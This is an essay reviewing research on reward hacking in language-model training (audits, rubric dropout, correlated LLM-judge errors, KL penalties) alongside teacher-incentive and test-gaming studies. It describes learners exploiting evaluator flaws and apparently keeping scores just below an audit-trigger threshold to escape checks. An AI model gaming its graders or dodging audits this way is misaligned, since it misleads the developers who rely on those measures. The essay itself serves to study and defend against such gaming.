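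Rare checks can be enough in other settings. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented a collapse in accuracy by giving the grader the right answer to 1% of the maths problems. They chose whole problems, so presumably every attempt at a chosen problem was graded by the same standard, whereas Wang, Du and colleagues audited single answers. That might explain the different results, but the tasks and rewards differed too.

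### Auditing suspicious answers

Wang, Du and colleagues used a second reward model, from the Llama family, to target audits. They audited an answer whenever the Qwen reward model's score exceeded the Llama model's by more than a fixed threshold. This raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, about the same as the 0.28 for random audits at the 5% rate.

That comparison slightly understates the benefit of targeting, because extra random audits brought diminishing gains. At the 20% rate, a thousand random audits added only about 0.08 points, and the learner ended with a lower win rate than under targeted audits despite 2.4 times as many checks. Still, targeted audits beat random audits at the 5% rate by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

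The amount of random auditing is predictable, but audits triggered by disagreement between two reward models can exceed their planned share. In one study, a threshold set to catch 5% of answers ended up catching 8.2%, because the models disagreed more as training went on.

A learner can also avoid audits by keeping its answers below a fixed threshold, much as New York's teachers could keep grades above the pass mark of 65. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more answers fell just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only a hint of evasion. Any evasion was on a small scale, because the share of audited answers went up.

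Two remedies that need fewer resources than audits gave lower win rates than using no audits. A penalty on length cut the average answer from 424 tokens to 152, and the win rate fell to 60.4%. Rewarding each answer with the lower of the two reward models' scores lengthened answers to 728 tokens, and the win rate fell to 61.4%. The same learner had also produced very long answers when trained with the Llama reward model alone. The evidence against the second remedy is mixed, because the gold reward, which was not used in that training, was slightly higher with the remedy than without it. Both results come from only two runs.

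### Hiding part of the rubric

Audits add a better evaluator, while another approach keeps the same evaluator but makes its scoring harder to predict. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, and GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a rubric of about 30 criteria. Many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy every time by opening with a bulleted summary.

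Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the learner on questions from other collections. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge, gave the gold score. On the medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter learner's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

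Rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison among them stays fair. The table shows gold scores and the gap between the two judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter learner.

| Questions | Rubric hidden | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average gap between judges, steps 400–600 |
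|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 points |
| Medical | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Hiding part of the rubric slowed the decline in the gold score but didn't stop it. With half the science rubric hidden, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

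This is about what one would expect from the arithmetic. If each criterion stays in the reward half the time, every answer's advantage over the others halves on average, including an advantage gained by a trick. The answers differ only in how reliable their reward is. Suppose two answers each lead the others by 10 points, one by satisfying a single criterion worth 10 and the other by satisfying ten criteria worth one each. When each criterion is hidden half the time, both leads average 5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 5 and the second only 1.6, so the broadly better answer gets a steadier reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

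Hiding too much of the rubric leaves too little to learn from. On the medical questions, hiding 60% of it gave a slightly lower gold score than hiding nothing. Near-duplicate criteria are a separate problem because they are rarely all hidden at once. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a block raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six comparisons.

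The smaller differences could be chance, because nearly all the results come from single runs. The researchers ran the 50% setting twice in one case, with a 4-billion-parameter learner on medical questions, and the average gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. The full rubric gave 23.2%. A gain of one or two points on the medical questions is therefore weak evidence, while the gain of 6 to 7 points in science is more convincing.

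### Changing the test every year

Schools can make tests unpredictable by drawing new questions each year. The forum post *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"* imagines a multiplication test that always asks for 5×5 and 7×8. A class that memorises those two answers gets full marks while knowing 2% of the table up to 10×10. With two random questions each year, the same class can expect to score 2%, and the best way to prepare is to learn the whole table. The post suggests drawing a set number of questions from each level of difficulty, so that no test contains only 1×1 and 1×2.

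Rubric dropout is a weaker version of this idea. It hides some criteria at each training step, but the learner is still scored on every criterion over the course of training and is never rewarded for a quality that the rubric leaves out. Random drawing has the same limit when the pool is narrow, as it was in Texas, where each year's new questions looked much like the previous year's.

Drawing random questions is also hard for some subjects. One commenter on the post asks how anybody would test whether pupils can make music or hold a conversation in Spanish without sending a skilled examiner to spend time with each child.

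An organisation may also prefer a predictable test. One participant in the discussion describes running a university's entrance exams, where answers leaked every year because testing took several days. The participant assembled new versions each day from a larger pool of questions, and says marking became easier. The university went back to the old system the next year. The participant suspects senior staff had been selling the answers, but has no proof.

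### Paying teachers by rank

Koretz and Béguin objected to fully unpredictable tests partly because results would be hard to compare between years. The bonus scheme in *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2010) avoids this problem by using only pupils' ranks.

The scheme groups each pupil with all the others who started the year at the same level. At the end of the year, everyone takes the same test, and each pupil gets a percentile within their group. A teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of their pupils' percentiles. If a teacher's three pupils do as well as or better than 40%, 70% and 90% of their groups, the sum is 2.0. In effect, each percentile is the share of contests the teacher won against teachers of similar pupils.

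Doubling everyone's marks, or making the exam easier without changing the pupils' order, has no effect on the bonuses, so there is no reward for pressing a testing agency to adjust its scale. The authority can therefore use new questions in a new format each year, which removes much of the reward for coaching because teachers have no repeated questions to drill. Because every pupil's rank counts, teachers also have no reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark.

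Barlevy and Neal show that the bonus for moving from the bottom of the group to the top should be R/h, where R is the value to a pupil of one more hour of good teaching and h is the amount by which that hour raises the pupil's chance of beating an equally well-taught rival. If the hour is worth $5 and raises the chance by one percentage point, the bonus is $500 per pupil. The extra hour then earns the teacher $5 on average, the same as its value to the pupil. Under the paper's assumptions, this bonus leads all teachers to choose the best level of effort for society, provided that luck influences results enough. If luck had very little influence, a tiny advantage would win nearly every contest, so the correct bonus would be small and some teachers might be better off making less effort.

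Rubric dropout also depends on comparisons within a group, so it doesn't matter if one step's criteria are easier than the last step's.

The evidence from schools is mixed. *Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China, where pay for percentile outperformed bonuses for class averages or average gains, and pupils throughout the class benefited. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay for percentile in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that paid teachers when pupils reached any of several levels. Both schemes raised scores. An earlier version, *Left Behind by Optimal Design* (2018), found the simpler scheme at least as effective and found signs that pay for percentile favoured the strongest pupils. Both trials compared ways of turning test results into pay, so they are weak evidence on whether a new test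 each year prevents coaching.

Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does not address cheating or qualities that the test leaves out, such as curiosity. Ranks also cannot show whether pupils in general are learning more, because the average percentile is always the same. Barlevy and Neal therefore recommend a second, no-stakes test to track achievement.

### Separating teaching from grading

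A teacher who marks their own pupils can raise scores without teaching them anything. In Education Next's *Why Teachers Shouldn't Grade Their Own Students*, Tom Arnett compares this arrangement to having gymnastics judges coach the gymnasts they will score. Parents complain about strict grades but rarely about generous ones, so teachers are under pressure to be lenient. Generous grades also mislead teachers about how well they are teaching. Arnett would still have teachers study and comment on pupils' work, but someone else would give the grades that count.

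Arnett offers an argument without data, but the bunched exam scores in New York are the kind of result it predicts. An outside examiner has much less reason than a pupil's own teacher to raise a 64 to a 65. But separate marking doesn't stop teachers from preparing pupils for a predictable exam, and central scoring didn't prevent inflation in Texas. If outside exams replaced teachers' grades entirely, schools could also lose information about work that is hard to examine from outside, such as a term's progress in music.

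### Separate evaluators with the same errors

For an AI model, the equivalent of an outside examiner is an evaluator, or a panel of evaluators, that didn't take part in its training. A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes, but judges from different companies may still make the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority's answer counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

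effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that figure above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other collections of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found the same pattern in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*,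 where 32 judges tested on similar tasks provided only about two effective votes.

Choosing a panel's judges carefully helps a little. In panels of five or seven, Li, Yu and Li replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different errors. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit by splitting each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. For J judges whose own errors are equally large,

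variance of the panel's error = shared variance + own variance / J

If the judges' shared error and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 1, the total error variance is 2 for one judge, 1.25 for the average of a panel of four and 1.03 for a panel of 32. Adding judges reduces only the independent part. Disagreement among the judges also reflects only that part, so developers can't use it to detect a shared error. If ten judges all give an essay 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 6 and contain something that makes all ten overrate it.

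A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) leads to the same conclusion for training. As a developer adds reward models, the results approach those of training on the gold reward if the models have no shared bias, but otherwise converge on whatever the biased average rewards. Rentschler and Roberts saw this in practice when their learner found phrases that most of a four-model panel accepted.

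Afrin and Shihab note that panels of reward models often helped in earlier experiments, especially when the members differed before their training as reward models. To detect the remaining errors, they recommend outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. A program that can test the answer may be a more independent examiner than another company's chatbot.

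### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. In the science experiment with rubric dropout, the ordinary run reached a gold score of 67.5% near step 200. Keeping that version would have given a developer a better model than dropout produced later in training, when its scores averaged 57.4%. But finding the peak required regular scores from the expensive judge. Stopping early also doesn't fix the evaluator's flaws, so the next run could exploit them.

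A KL penalty needs no outside measure during training, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes it as a widely used remedy. In single runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a very weak penalty, and by no more than 0.007 with penalties 10 and 50 times as strong. But Liu and colleagues found that none of four penalty strengths prevented a sharp fall when learners trained against judges that output only a number.

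A penalty can keep a learner from reaching the point where quality falls, but a developer still needs an outside measure to know how strong to make the penalty.

### When the audit measure starts to steer

Using an audit measure to change the learner makes that measure less useful as an audit. In the audit experiments, the gold reward ended at 1.67 both without audits and with targeted ones, yet the separate judges put the targeted version 6.5 points ahead. Random audits at the 20% rate produced a higher gold reward than targeted audits but a lower win rate. The judges are also flawed, and these differences don't prove that the learner was exploiting the gold reward. But ranking the remedies by gold reward alone would have produced a different order.

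The same would happen to NAEP if states began paying teachers for gains on it. Schools would prepare for its questions, and its trends would need checking against another test. In slides on teacher pay, Neal warns that making one assessment system "serve two functions" creates "two failures". The no-stakes test that Barlevy and Neal recommend can track achievement only while no bonuses depend on it.

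The damage depends on how heavily the developer uses the audit measure to steer the model. Using it to choose among 30 saved versions is best-of-30 selection, which is far lighter than rewarding every answer with it for 600 steps. Even light use has some effect, because the version with the highest score probably owes part of that score to luck. When Wang, Du and colleagues simulated runs in which quality never fell, taking the highest of many noisy readings as the peak made quality appear to fall by 0.09 standard deviations. Scoring the chosen version again on new questions would remove that kind of luck. If the model has instead learned to exploit a flaw in the audit measure, new questions won't help, and the developer needs an evaluator with different flaws that has had no influence on the training.
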